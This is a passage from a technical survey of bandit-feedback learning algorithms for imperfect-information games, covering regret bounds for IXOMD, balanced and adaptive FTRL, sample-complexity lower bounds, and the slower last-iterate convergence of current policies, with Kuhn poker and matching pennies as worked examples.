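Z_2 = 0.5 + 0.5 · e^{−0.3333} ≈ 0.8583

Z_1 = 0.5 + 0.5 · e^0 · 0.8583 ≈ 0.9291.

| Decision | New probability of the chosen action | New probability of the other action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 · 0.8583/0.9291 ≈ 0.462 | 0.5/0.9291 ≈ 0.538 |
| Second | 0.5 · 0.7165/0.8583 ≈ 0.417 | 0.5/0.8583 ≈ 0.583 |

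The first action becomes less likely even though it had no immediate loss, because it led to the loss at the second decision. The probability of taking both chosen actions falls from 0.25 to 0.193, while the probability of repeating the first action and switching at the second decision rises from 0.25 to 0.269. With plain importance sampling, the loss estimate at the second decision would be 4 instead of 3.333, and the chosen actions would have probabilities of 0.455 and 0.401 after the update.

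An update changes at most A probabilities at each of H information sets, so it takes time of order HA regardless of the tree's size. The algorithm of Farina and colleagues, by contrast, goes through the player's whole tree after every game.

### Splitting the regret

To bound the regret against a policy μ′, Kozuno and colleagues insert the estimated losses and split the result into three sums:

Σ_t ⟨μ^t − μ′, ℓ^t⟩ = Σ_t ⟨μ^t, ℓ^t − ℓ̃^t⟩ + Σ_t ⟨μ′, ℓ̃^t − ℓ^t⟩ + Σ_t ⟨μ^t − μ′, ℓ̃^t⟩.

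The player's regret is the sum of three terms, which are the amount by which the loss estimates understate the player's own loss, the amount by which they overstate the competitor's loss, and the regret of online mirror descent (OMD) on the estimated losses. The proof bounds each term with probability at least 1 − δ/3. Let ι = ln(3XA/δ).

**The player's own loss.** As with plain importance sampling, the estimated loss ⟨μ^t, ℓ̃^t⟩ is never more than H, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the random error over T games to H√(2Tι). There is also the bias from γ. At each information set and action, it contributes

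μ^t_{1:h} · ℓ^t_h · γ/(μ^t_{1:h} + γ) ≤ γ,

because the loss is at most 1. With XA such pairs, the bias is at most γXA per game and γTXA in total.

**The competitor's loss.** This is the sum that small divisors can inflate. Let ℓ̂ be the plain importance-sampled estimate at one information set and action. An elementary inequality for logarithms gives

ℓ̃ ≤ ln(1 + 2γℓ̂)/(2γ), and therefore e^{2γℓ̃} ≤ 1 + 2γℓ̂.

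Since ℓ̂ is correct on average, the mean of the right-hand side is 1 + 2γℓ, which is at most e^{2γℓ}. Multiplying over all games shows that the mean of exp(2γ Σ_t (ℓ̃^t − ℓ^t)) is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this exponential exceeds 3XA/δ with probability at most δ/(3XA). Otherwise

Σ_t (ℓ̃^t − ℓ^t) ≤ ι/(2γ).

This holds for all XA pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ/3. The competitor's products at any one information set sum to at most 1, so its total loss is overstated by at most Xι/(2γ). Because every entry of the loss vector is covered, μ′ can be any policy, even one picked after the last game, such as the best policy in hindsight. The bound of Farina and colleagues doesn't cover that policy.

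**The regret of OMD.** The update satisfies the identity

η⟨μ^t − μ′, ℓ̃^t⟩ = D(μ′‖μ^t) − D(μ′‖μ^{t+1}) + D(μ^t‖μ^{t+1}).

When one adds this up over all games, the first two distances cancel except at the ends, which leaves at most the distance from the uniform policy to μ′, or X ln A. The last distance measures how far the policy moves in one update. It is at most η²H times the sum of that game's loss estimates. In the worked update, for example, it is about 0.010, and the bound is 0.067. The exponential argument also limits the sum of all loss estimates over T games, to TXA + Hι/(2γ). Dividing by η gives a regret of at most

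X ln A/η + ηHTXA + ηH²ι/(2γ).

The tuning that Kozuno and colleagues choose is γ = √(ι/(2TA)) and η = √(ln A/(HTA)). Adding the three parts then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against every policy is at most

H√(2Tι) + X√(2TAι) + 2X√(HTA ln A) + H√(Hι ln A/2).

(The published theorem omits the factor 2 in the third term, which is the sum of two equal parts.) Up to logarithmic factors and powers of H, the regret is of order X√(AT). If both players use IXOMD, the gap of their average policies is therefore of order (X√A + Y√B)/√T with high probability. This γ depends on X through ι, but a player that doesn't know X can set γ = 1/√(2TA) and still have regret of the same order. A player that knows only T can set both constants to 1/√T, which raises the regret to order XA√T.

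For Kuhn poker with two decisions per player and δ = 0.05 for each, the full bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 135 million hands. Leaving out logarithms, powers of H and constant factors reduces that figure to 2.9 million.

### Why the cost of exploration disappears

With explicit exploration at rate β, the regret bound was about √T/β + βT, which gave a rate of T^(-1/4) in 2021. The corresponding terms for IX are about 1/γ + γT. The table shows both for T = 10^8, ignoring constants and the size of the game.

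| Method | Best setting | Cost of estimation | Cost of exploration or bias | Total per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit exploration | β = 0.01 | 10^6 | 10^6 | 0.02 |
| Implicit exploration | γ = 0.0001 | 10^4 | 10^4 | 0.0002 |

The rate improves because the bound on the estimation error no longer has a factor of √T. The earlier proof applied the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to the importance-sampled estimates, which allows for the largest possible error in every game. But an estimate is large only when the player takes an unlikely path, so large estimates are rare, and the exponential argument takes this into account. It also needs to rule out only overestimates of the competitor's loss, because underestimates make that part of the regret negative. The remaining parts of the IXOMD bound are also of order √T, so they don't change the rate.

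Kozuno and colleagues conjectured that the best possible regret is of order √(XAT), a factor of √X smaller than their own bound. Bai and colleagues later achieved this rate.

### Extensions to less feedback and changing opponents

Farina and colleagues had posed the open question about √T regret with high probability for players who see only their total loss. IXOMD answered it for players who see their own path. In 2025, Maiti and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for the total-loss case, with high-probability regret of order √(|Z|T ln N) against any adaptive opponent, where |Z| is the number of endings in the player's own tree and N is the number of the player's deterministic policies. Since N is at most 2^|Z|, the regret is at most of order |Z|√T. Maiti and colleagues put the best earlier bound for an efficient algorithm at |Z|²√T, although its proof formally covered only continuous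 sets of choices.

Their method represents each deterministic policy as a path through a graph and also uses IX, which requires nonnegative estimates. For a total loss l between −1 and 1, the algorithm assigns (1 + l)/(P + γ) to each edge on the chosen path and (1 − l)/(P + γ) to each intermediate node, where P is the probability of passing through that edge or node. The edge terms count the loss from the rest of the path several times, and the node terms subtract the excess. Without γ, the estimated difference between two paths of equal length is correct on average. An extra correction handles paths of different lengths. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the paper doesn't claim the linear-time updates that Farina and colleagues also asked for.

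*Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) kept updates of order HA and compared the player with a sequence of policies instead of a single one. If the sequence has K blocks with one policy each, and the player knows K, the expected regret is of order √(KHXAT), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm estimates losses without γ. After each game it mixes a small uniform component into the policy at the visited information sets, so that it can return to an action it had almost stopped playing. The player must know its own tree in advance. The theorem also assumes that the opponent fixes all its behaviour before play begins, so it gives no guarantee for self-play.

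## How few games can suffice, and which algorithms come close?

IXOMD needs on the order of (X²A + Y²B)/ε² games to reach a gap of ε, up to logarithms and powers of H. In 2022 Bai and colleagues replaced X² and Y² with X and Y, using two algorithms that account for the shape of each player's tree. They also proved that any algorithm must play the hardest games of a given size at least on the order of (XA + YB)/ε² times.

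### A bandit problem written as a game

The proof of the lower bound starts from a bandit problem with K arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose this probability is 1/2 for every arm except one, for which it is 1/2 + Δ. Over n pulls of each arm, the good arm gives about nΔ more rewards than another arm, while chance alone shifts the count by about √n. A learner therefore needs about 1/Δ² pulls of an arm to tell whether it is the good one. Any of the K arms could be the good one, so the learner needs about K/Δ² pulls in total. With far fewer, it will often choose the good arm less than half the time and lose at least Δ/2 per pull on average. Setting Δ proportional to ε shows that a loss of at most ε per pull requires on the order of K/ε² pulls.

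Bai and colleagues then write the bandit as a game. The max-player chooses among A actions at each of H steps, each sequence of choices leads to its own information set, and the min-player has no influence. Only the last step can give a reward, with a probability that depends on the whole sequence. Each of the A^H sequences is therefore an arm, and each play of the game is one pull. An algorithm that solved all such games with fewer than order A^H/ε² plays would violate the bandit lower bound.

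The number of information sets is X = 1 + A + … + A^(H−1), which is at most twice its last term, so A^H is at least XA/2. With two actions and ten steps, for example, there are 1,024 arms and 1,023 information sets. The mirror image of this game, where only the min-player has choices, gives a lower bound of order YB/ε² in the same way. For a certain constant c, any algorithm that plays fewer than c(XA + YB)/ε² games has an expected gap of at least ε in one of these two games. The same reduction shows that when T is at least XA, a player's expected regret is at least of order √(XAT) in some game.

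This game has no hidden information and no opponent, so the lower bound measures only how many games the learner needs to try out its own options. The upper bounds below imply that hidden information and a learning opponent increase this number by at most logarithmic factors and powers of H.

Fiegel and colleagues sharpened the bound. Theirs applies to algorithms that need to succeed only with probability 1 − δ, and it grows with ln(1/(4δ)). It is also larger by a factor of H when the number of actions can differ between information sets. Let A_X be the max-player's number of actions summed over its information sets, and B_Y the same sum for the min-player. If each of the max-player's X information sets has A actions, then A_X = XA.

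In their hard game the max-player chooses among K actions at the first step and then has H − 1 forced moves, so A_X = KH. The reward from the first choice repeats at every step. A difference of ε in the total reward then requires a difference of only ε/H per step, and finding the best action takes about

K/(ε/H)² = KH²/ε² = H·A_X/ε²

games. Counting both players gives H(A_X + B_Y)/ε². The rewards in this game are deterministic but look random to the player. Chance draws one of 2^K starting states, each a string of K bits, and the k-th bit is the reward for the k-th action. The player can't tell the starting states apart.

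The extra factor depends on rewards at every step, so this construction doesn't apply to poker, where the only reward comes at the end. The factor also disappears from the lower bound if every information set offers A ≥ 2 actions. In that case H can't be large, because the tree at least doubles in width at every step. A player with a million information sets and two actions at each can have at most 19 steps. Powers of H therefore matter most in long games with many forced moves.

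### Balancing a lopsided tree

Suppose a player first goes left or right. Left always leads to the same information set, while right leads to one of nine, depending on chance and the opponent. Each of these ten information sets again offers two actions. A player who chooses uniformly reaches the left information set in half its games.

Balanced exploration chooses each action in proportion to the number of information sets it leads to, so here it goes left with probability 1/10. The table is for the case where the nine information sets on the right are equally likely.

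| | Uniform | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going left | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| The information set on the left comes up | 1 game in 2 | 1 game in 10 |
| Each information set on the right comes up | 1 game in 18 | 1 game in 10 |
| Player's own probability of left, then a given action | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| Player's own probability of right, then a given action | 1/4 | 9/20 |

The proofs use the last two rows. For any competitor policy μ′, each path's probability under μ′ is divided by its probability under the exploring policy. The sum of these ratios measures how much sampling noise can distort the competitor's estimated loss. Under uniform exploration, the sum over second-step actions is 4 for a competitor that always goes left and 9 × 4 = 36 for one that always goes right. Under balanced exploration, it is 20 for both competitors and for every mixture of them.

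In general, balanced exploration makes the sum at step h equal to X_h·A for every competitor, where X_h is the number of information sets at that step. An action that leads to many information sets contributes many terms, but balanced exploration plays it proportionally more often, so the two effects cancel. The total over all steps is XA. Uniform exploration doesn't guarantee this, and if one sequence of binary choices leads to almost all the information sets of a ten-step game, the sum under uniform exploration can be about 2^9 = 512 times as large.

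Farina, Kroer and Sandholm had earlier balanced their exploration by the number of endings. Bai and colleagues instead use H exploring policies, one for each step of the game. The policy for step h balances the information sets at step h and plays uniformly from that step on. A single policy would not be enough, because balancing one step can leave another unbalanced. Suppose the information set on the left at step 2 leads to 900 information sets at step 3, and the nine on the right lead to 100 in total. The policy for step 3 then goes left nine times out of ten, so it reaches the nine information sets on the right only one time in ten, while the policy for step 2 reaches them nine times out of ten.

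### Balanced OMD

Balanced OMD is IXOMD with different weights. Let w_h(x, a) be the probability that the balanced policy for step h gives to the player's own path to x and a. In the example, w_2 is 1/20 after going left and 9/20 after going right. The algorithm uses these weights in the estimate and in the distance:

ℓ̃^t_h(x, a) = (1 − r^t_h) / (μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) + γ·w_h(x, a)) if game t passed through x and a, and 0 otherwise,

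D(μ‖μ′) = Σ [μ_{1:h}(x, a)/w_h(x, a)] · ln( μ_h(a|x)/μ′_h(a|x) ).

The new policy again minimises η⟨μ, ℓ̃^t⟩ + D(μ‖μ^t), and the program again works backwards along the path it has just played. It starts from Z_{H+1} = 1 and computes

E_h = η·w_h·ℓ̃_h − (w_h/w_{h+1})·ln Z_{h+1},

Z_h = 1 − μ_h(a_h|x_h) + μ_h(a_h|x_h)·e^{−E_h}.

At step H the second term of E_h is zero. The program then multiplies the chosen action's probability by e^{−E_h}/Z_h and every other action's probability by 1/Z_h. If all weights were 1, this would be the IXOMD update. An update still takes time of order HA.

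The weights give every information set its own step size. At the second step of the example, the step size is η/20 on the left and 9η/20 on the right. Each visit to a rarely reached information set therefore changes the policy there more.

The next table compares the main parts of the two regret bounds, where ι is a logarithmic term.

| Source of regret | IXOMD | Balanced OMD |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the player's own estimated loss | γTXA | γTH |
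| Overestimates of the competitor's loss | Xι/(2γ) | XAι/γ |
| Distance from the uniform policy to the competitor | X ln A/η | XA ln A/η |
| Movement of the policy in each update | ηHTXA | ηH³T |

Apart from powers of H, two entries get worse by a factor of about A and the other two improve by a factor of XA. The bias explains the improvement. In IXOMD, each of the XA entries of the loss vector can contribute up to γ to the bias per game. In Balanced OMD, an entry contributes at most γ·w_h·ℓ_h. The sum of w_h·ℓ_h over the entries at step h is the average loss that the balanced policy for that step would incur there, which is at most 1. The total bias over all H steps is therefore at most γH per game, regardless of the size of the tree.

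The best γ makes the first two rows equal, and their sum is then proportional to the square root of their product. That product falls from order X²AT to order HXAT, and the last two rows improve similarly. The hardest step in the proof is bounding how much the policy moves, because ln Z_1 has no simple closed form. Bai and colleagues instead bound the first and second derivatives of ln Z_1 with respect to the losses.

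With γ = √(XAι/(HT)) and η = √(XA ln A/(H³T)), the regret is at most

7√(H³XATι), where ι = ln(3HXA/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound holds against any opponent. In self-play, the average policies reach a gap of ε with high probability after on the order of H³(XA + YB)/ε² games. This confirms the conjecture of Kozuno and colleagues about the best possible regret, up to logarithms and powers of H. Each player has to know the structure of its own tree in advance to compute the weights.

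### Sampling with one policy and evaluating another

The second algorithm, Balanced CFR, estimates the counterfactual loss L for the local learner at each information set. In each round, the max-player plays H games while the min-player's policy stays fixed at ν^t. For h = 1, …, H, it does the following.

1. Follow the balanced policy for step h up to and including that step, and then switch to the current policy μ^t.
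2. Add up the losses from step h to the end of the game.
3. Divide this total by w_h(x_h, a_h) to estimate L at the information set x_h and action a_h reached at step h. The estimates for the other pairs at that step are zero.

The first part of each game spreads visits across all the information sets. The second part makes the estimate correct on average for the current policy. Each game provides an estimate for only one step, so covering all H steps takes H games. The players then swap roles for another H games, in which the min-player explores while the max-player plays μ^t. Both players update after the full round of 2H games.

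The local learner is Hedge, the same exponential rule that OMD uses for a single decision:

μ^{t+1}_h(a|x) ∝ μ^t_h(a|x) · e^{−η·w_h(x, a)·L̃^t_h(x, a)}.

Here the weight w_h cancels the divisor in L̃, so the exponent is η times the loss the player observed from step h on. That loss is at most H, so the update contains no large numbers and the algorithm needs no implicit exploration.

With η = √(XAι/(H³T)), where ι = ln(10XA/δ), the current policies have regret at most 9√(H³XATι) after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of H³(XA + YB)/ε² rounds, or H⁴(XA + YB)/ε² games. If the local learners use regret matching instead of Hedge, XA² and YB² replace XA and YB. Regret matching has no step size to tune, which is one reason many practical programs use it instead.

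The algorithm requires the same knowledge of the tree as Balanced OMD. It also needs the opponent to keep its strategy fixed for H games at a time, which is easy to arrange when one program runs both players. Its regret bound excludes losses from exploration, while the bound for Balanced OMD includes them.

*Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games* (2023) studies a related scheme called fixed sampling. The players again explore in turn, but each keeps one exploration policy throughout, so the importance weights can't grow as the current policy changes. In the earlier Kuhn poker example of folding a king, a fixed uniform sampling policy keeps the estimate at 3, however rarely the current policy takes that path.

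Since the divisor for a given path is constant, a local learner can absorb it into its step size, as Balanced CFR does. *Local and adaptive mirror descents* points to two advantages of removing the divisor: lower variance makes the method more suitable for games too large for a table, and the current policy can adapt more aggressively because it no longer has to explore.

### Balanced FTRL

Fiegel and colleagues removed most of the remaining powers of H. Their algorithms use "follow the regularised leader" (FTRL), which minimises the sum of all past estimated losses plus a penalty called the regulariser, whereas OMD uses only the latest estimate.

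Balanced FTRL balances the environment instead of the player. It imagines that chance and the opponent lead to each possible next information set with a probability proportional to the number of actions in the subtree that starts there. Let p*(x) be the product of these imaginary probabilities on the way to x. In the lopsided tree, p* is 1 for the information set on the left and 1/9 for each one on the right. For any policy μ, the numbers p*(x)·μ_{1:h}(x, a) at one step then add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the pairs of information sets and actions at that step. The update is

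μ^t = argmin over μ of ⟨μ, L̃^{t−1}⟩ + Σ_h Ψ_h(p*·μ_{1:h})/η_h,

where L̃^{t−1} is now the sum of the loss estimates from the first t − 1 games, and Ψ_h is the negative entropy of the distribution at step h. The constant in the divisor of the loss estimates is γ_h/p*(x). In the example it is nine times as large on the right as on the left, the same ratio as in Balanced OMD.

Fiegel and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

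(√(2 ln A_X) + 3√(2ι)) · √(H·A_X·T), where ι = ln(3A_X/δ).

The two players therefore need on the order of H(A_X + B_Y)/ε² games, a factor of H² fewer than with Balanced OMD. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the lower bound for games where the number of actions varies between information sets. If every information set has the same number of actions, choosing larger γ_h and η_h at the early steps removes the remaining factor of H and matches the lower bound for that case.

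These figures are for Shannon entropy. With Shannon entropy, each update takes time of order HA. Tsallis entropy, which uses powers of the probabilities instead of logarithms, slightly improves the first term in the bound, but each update then requires solving an optimisation problem over all A_X actions. Either way, the player has to know its own tree in advance to compute p*, and the computation takes time of order A_X.

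### Adaptive FTRL

Adaptive FTRL needs no prior knowledge of the tree, because it replaces p* with an estimate of how often chance and the opponent have actually led to each information set. When game t passes through x and a, the algorithm adds

1/(μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) + γ^t_h(x, a))

to a running total P̃(x, a). Apart from the small bias due to γ, one such term has an average equal to the probability that chance and the opponent lead to x, because the player's own probability cancels. After t games the total is therefore about t times the average of that probability.

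The totals then determine the tuning constants:

γ^t_h(x, a) = γ/(1 + P̃(x, a)), and η^t_h(x) = the smallest value of η/(1 + P̃(x′)) over x and all x′ that can follow it.

P̃(x′) is the average of the totals for the actions at x′. The policy minimises the sum of the past estimated losses plus a dilated entropy distance from the uniform policy, in which each information set has weight 1/η^t_h(x). Information sets that come up often get smaller step sizes. An information set the player has never reached has a total of zero, so it doesn't affect the minimum and the algorithm doesn't need to know it exists. Updates again take O(HA) time.

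With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

6H√(ι′·v·A_X·T), where ι′ = ln(3A_X·T/δ) and v = 1 + log₂(1 + T).

The resulting bound is on the order of H²(A_X + B_Y)/ε² games. This is smaller than the bound for IXOMD, the best earlier algorithm that works without knowing the tree, by a factor of at least X or Y, whichever is less. Tuning η and γ requires a value for A_X. A player who doesn't know it can start with a guess and double it whenever the tree turns out to be larger, which changes the bound only by a constant factor. Fiegel and colleagues left open whether an algorithm of this kind could avoid the extra factor H.

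### The bounds side by side

All upper bounds in the table hold with high probability and apply to average policies. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms. For Kuhn poker, the calculation uses A_X = B_Y = 12 and H = 2, the largest number of decisions a player can face in one hand. The last column uses the full published bounds, constants and logarithms included, with δ = 0.05 for each player.

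| Algorithm | Year | Games for a gap of ε | Needs its own tree in advance | Kuhn poker, ε = 0.01 | With constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR with explicit exploration (Farina and Sandholm) | 2021 | polynomial in the tree size, divided by ε⁴ | only for the polynomial constant | over 100 million | – |
| IXOMD | 2021 | H(X²A + Y²B)/ε² | no | 2.9 million | 135 million |
| Balanced OMD | 2022 | H³(XA + YB)/ε² | yes | 1.9 million | 1.4 billion |
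| Balanced CFR | 2022 | H⁴(XA + YB)/ε² | yes | 3.8 million | 9.7 billion |
| Balanced FTRL | 2022 | H(A_X + B_Y)/ε² | yes | 480,000 | 165 million |
| Adaptive FTRL | 2022 | H²(A_X + B_Y)/ε² | no | 960,000 | 82 billion |
| Lower bound, equal numbers of actions | 2022 | (XA + YB)/ε² | | 240,000 | |
| Lower bound, varying numbers of actions | 2022 | H(A_X + B_Y)/ε² | | 480,000 | |

(Fiegel and colleagues list IXOMD with H². In the bound derived earlier, however, the terms that grow with X contribute only one factor of H.)

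The lower bounds describe the hardest games with as many actions as Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker itself may need far fewer hands.

The last two columns rank the algorithms differently. With only six information sets per player, IXOMD has the best full guarantee, because saving a factor of X doesn't make up for larger constants. The logarithms alone multiply Adaptive FTRL's figure by more than a thousand. In larger games, Balanced FTRL has a better guarantee than IXOMD. Leduc poker, for example, gives each player 1,092 actions in total and at most three at a time, so X is at least 364, which outweighs the difference in constants. These are all worst-case guarantees, and in experiments by Fiegel and colleagues the tuned algorithms performed much more alike than their bounds suggest.

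### A reported rate below the lower bound

Meng and Gao (2022) report a much faster rate for their algorithm, SIX-OMD, in *Generalized Bandit Regret Minimizer Framework in Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Game*. They give its gap as √(M_X/T) + √(M_Y/T), where M_X is the largest possible sum of the entries in a max-player's sequence-form policy. They describe M_X as exponentially smaller than X.

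The reported rate can't hold in general. In the hard game of Bai and colleagues, the player's products add up to 1 at each step, so M_X is about H. With two actions and 20 steps, the rate would give about 20/ε² games. But the game contains a bandit problem with 2^20 arms, so the lower bound is on the order of 10^6/ε². Even a single decision among A actions contradicts the rate, because M_X then doesn't depend on A, while the regret of every bandit algorithm must grow with √A in the worst case.

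The error is in how the proof treats the learning algorithm inside SIX-OMD. Before each game, SIX-OMD draws a deterministic policy from its current policy and plays it. It then divides the observed loss by 1 + γ, where 1 is the deterministic policy's probability of the path. This keeps the estimates small, but they no longer correct for how rarely the current policy takes a path. The regret bound contains a separate term for the regret of this learning algorithm. Meng and Gao treat the term as negligible, citing an algorithm that has constant regret when it receives complete loss vectors, but SIX-OMD supplies the loss from only one path per game.

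A single choice between two actions with losses of 1/4 and 3/4 shows the effect. If the player chooses them with probabilities p and 1 − p, their average estimated losses are p/4 and 3(1 − p)/4, ignoring γ. An exponential update shifts probability away from the action with the larger estimate until the two estimates are equal, at p = 3/4. The player then loses 3/8 per game on average but would lose only 1/4 by always choosing the first action, so its regret grows by 1/8 per game.

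M_X is relevant under full feedback, where the player sees the whole loss vector after each game. Bai and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(H³·M_X·T·ln A) for ordinary CFR in this setting.

### Faster rates on favourable games

The lower bound of order √T allows a different hard game for each T. In the bandit construction, the good arm's advantage Δ shrinks as T grows, so it stays just too small to detect. In a fixed game the advantage stays the same, and an algorithm can eventually do better than order √T.

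Ito, Luo, Tsuchiya and Wu used this in 2025 for matrix games in self-play. Their algorithm is Tsallis-INF, a form of FTRL with Tsallis entropy, and each player sees only its own reward. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as regret of order log T, with a constant that depends on the game. Divided by T, this regret falls much faster than T^(-1/2). However, the 2026 paper defines regret as the largest expected regret against a fixed action. As with the bandit method of Farina and colleagues, bounding that quantity doesn't bound the expected gap of the average policies.

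The 2026 paper itself drops the assumption of self-play. Against an arbitrary opponent, ordinary regret of order √T is unavoidable, so Ito and colleagues compare the player's reward with an easier target. The target is the pure maximin value, the most that a player can guarantee without randomising. If the game has a strict pure equilibrium, where any other action would leave a player worse off, Tsallis-INF falls short of the target by a total of at most order

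(1/Δ_c) · Σ log T/Δ_x

in expectation. The sum runs over the player's other actions, Δ_x is the cost of choosing action x at the equilibrium, and Δ_c is the smallest cost to the opponent of deviating. An opponent can mislead the learner by deviating, but each deviation gives a player who sticks to the equilibrium action at least Δ_c more than the target, which pays for the confusion. With two actions and all costs equal to 0.1, the expression is about 1,400 after a million rounds, roughly the same as √(2T). After 100 million rounds it is about 1,800, while √(2T) has grown to 14,000.

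If no pure equilibrium exists, the total shortfall stays below a constant, 16m/Δ + 2, for m actions and rewards between −1 and 1. Here Δ is the value of the game minus the pure maximin value. Ordinary regret after T rounds is at most 8√(mT) + 2, while the target falls behind the value of the game by ΔT, which eventually exceeds the regret bound. In matching pennies the constant is 34, but the target is a reward of −1 per round, so the theorem guarantees only that the player will do little worse than lose every time.

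A second algorithm, Maximin-UCB, also achieves order log T, with a different constant that can be much smaller. It requires the player to see the opponent's actions.

Ito and colleagues extend both results to bilinear games with large finite sets of actions, with bounds that depend at most logarithmically on the number of actions. Games with hidden information fit this form, because the expected reward is linear in each player's sequence form and every deterministic policy can count as one action. But these games seldom have a strict pure equilibrium. If the opponent's equilibrium policy prevents the game from reaching one of a player's information sets, the player can change its plan there without changing its expected reward, so the equilibrium isn't strict.

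Kuhn poker has no pure equilibrium. A first player who doesn't randomise can guarantee at best −1/6 of an ante per hand, by always passing and then calling a bet only with a king. The value of the game is −1/18, so a first player could meet the target in every hand and still do 1/9 of an ante worse than an equilibrium policy guarantees. For games like this, the results of 2025 and 2026 do not improve on the T^(-1/2) rate for the exploitability gap of the average policies.

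## Why do the current policies converge more slowly than their average?

The T^(-1/2) rate applies to the average of all policies used during learning. The players' current policies can stay far from equilibrium however long they learn. Last-iterate convergence means that the current policies themselves approach equilibrium. With full feedback, they can do so as fast as the average. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for matrix games whose current policies have a gap of order 1/T, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of actions, which matches the best rate for averages. Under bandit feedback, the current policies converge more slowly because an opponent close to equilibrium can make all of a player's actions almost equally good, and the player then learns very little from its payoffs.

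### Why the average is not always enough

Averaging takes little computation when a policy is a table of probabilities. *The Harder Path* points out that it is not clear how to compute the average when a neural network represents the policy. Averaging the weights of two networks generally does not produce the average of their policies. The remaining option is to store all past networks and draw from them, but the number of stored networks grows with T.

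The current policies also matter to anyone who learns during real play. If a security service changes its patrols every night, an attacker who has worked out tonight's policy can exploit it, even if the year's average policy is hard to exploit. Low regret doesn't rule this out. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* explains that low regret requires good policies in most games, while last-iterate convergence requires them in every game.

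A useful guarantee must also hold at every game t, not only at a final game T fixed in advance. Cai and colleagues note that a guarantee for game T alone is trivial to achieve by running any low-regret algorithm for T − 1 games and then playing the average policy in game T. This gives a T^(-1/2) rate in the last game but no guarantee for the others. The limits below apply to guarantees for every game, often called anytime guarantees.

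### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, both players choose heads with probability 1/2 in equilibrium. Suppose that both receive full feedback and use the exponential update with step size η. Let x and y be the amounts by which the matching player's and the opponent's probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Near the equilibrium, one update changes them to approximately

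x + (η/2)y and y − (η/2)x.

The matching player follows the opponent towards heads, the opponent then moves towards tails to avoid a match, and the matching player follows again. Each update rotates the point (x, y) around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²/4), which is always greater than 1. The table shows one full turn for η = 0.1.

| Updates | Matching player's probability of heads | Opponent's probability of heads |
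|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 63 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 94 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 126 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Averaged over these 126 updates, both probabilities are within 0.002 of 1/2, but the current policies end up 17% further from equilibrium than they began. A smaller step size slows the spiral without reversing it. Under bandit feedback, the players' loss estimates also contain random errors.

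Regularisation makes the policies spiral inwards instead of outwards. Suppose each player adds τ ln μ(a) to the loss of every action a, where μ(a) is its current probability of playing a. The logarithm is very negative for rare actions, so the extra term pulls the policy towards uniform play. The update for x becomes (1 − ητ)x + (η/2)y, and similarly for y. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the distance from equilibrium halves about every 185 updates. The equilibrium of matching pennies is uniform, so the pull does not change where the policies converge. In other games it moves the point of convergence away from the true equilibrium, leaving a gap of order τ. An algorithm therefore has to reduce τ as it learns, which weakens the pull that stops the cycling.

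### A game that equilibrium play hides

*The Harder Path* proved in 2025 that no choice of regularisation can fully solve this problem for players who don't see each other's actions. The proof uses games with two actions per player. Each entry below is the probability that the max-player wins 1 from the min-player.

| | Max-player goes left | Max-player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Min-player goes up | 2/3 − θ | 1/3 + θ |
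| Min-player goes down | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The players don't know θ, which lies between −1/12 and 1/12. The max-player's only equilibrium policy is to go left with probability 1/2, whatever θ is. The min-player should go up with probability 1/(2 − 6θ), which is 0.515 for θ = 0.01 and 0.485 for θ = −0.01. If the min-player picks a probability on the wrong side of 1/2, the gap is at least |θ|/2.

Now let the max-player go left with probability 1/2 + z. The min-player then loses with probability

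1/2 + z/3 − 2zθ if it goes up, and 1/2 − z/3 if it goes down.

The unknown θ appears only in the product zθ. If the max-player is at equilibrium, z is 0 and both actions lose half the time, so the min-player learns nothing about θ however many games it plays. It learns only when the max-player deviates, but a deviation of z leaves a gap of about |z|/3. As in the bandit lower bound, telling θ from −θ takes on the order of 1/(zθ)² games. The table gives this number for θ = 0.01, ignoring constants.

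| Max-player's deviation z | Gap caused by the deviation | Games the min-player needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 100 million |
| 0 | 0 | never enough |

The exponent 1/4 follows from this trade-off. Suppose an algorithm keeps the gap below t^(-a) in every game t. Then z is at most of order t^(-a), and the sum of z² over T games is at most of order T^(1−2a). Any θ smaller than about T^(-(1−2a)/2) is still undetectable after T games, so the min-player's gap can be that large. For that gap to be at most T^(-a), we need (1 − 2a)/2 ≥ a, or a ≤ 1/4.

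The max-player could get past this limit only by playing badly to help the min-player, which it can't do if the algorithm's guarantee must hold for every game. The limit is unrelated to the loss from exploration that led to the T^(-1/4) rate of 2021.

### In what sense the limit holds

The theorem measures the gap by (E[Gap^p])^(1/p). For p = 1 this is the expected gap, and for p = 2 it is the root mean square. For any p between 0 and 2, no algorithm can keep this quantity below

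(4^(-1/p)/118) · t^(-1/(2+p))

in all the games above, even if the guarantee only has to start after some finite number of games. The expected gap therefore can't shrink faster than t^(-1/3), with a constant of 1/472, and the root mean square can't shrink faster than t^(-1/4), with a constant of 1/236. For p above 2 the paper proves the same bound as for p = 2.

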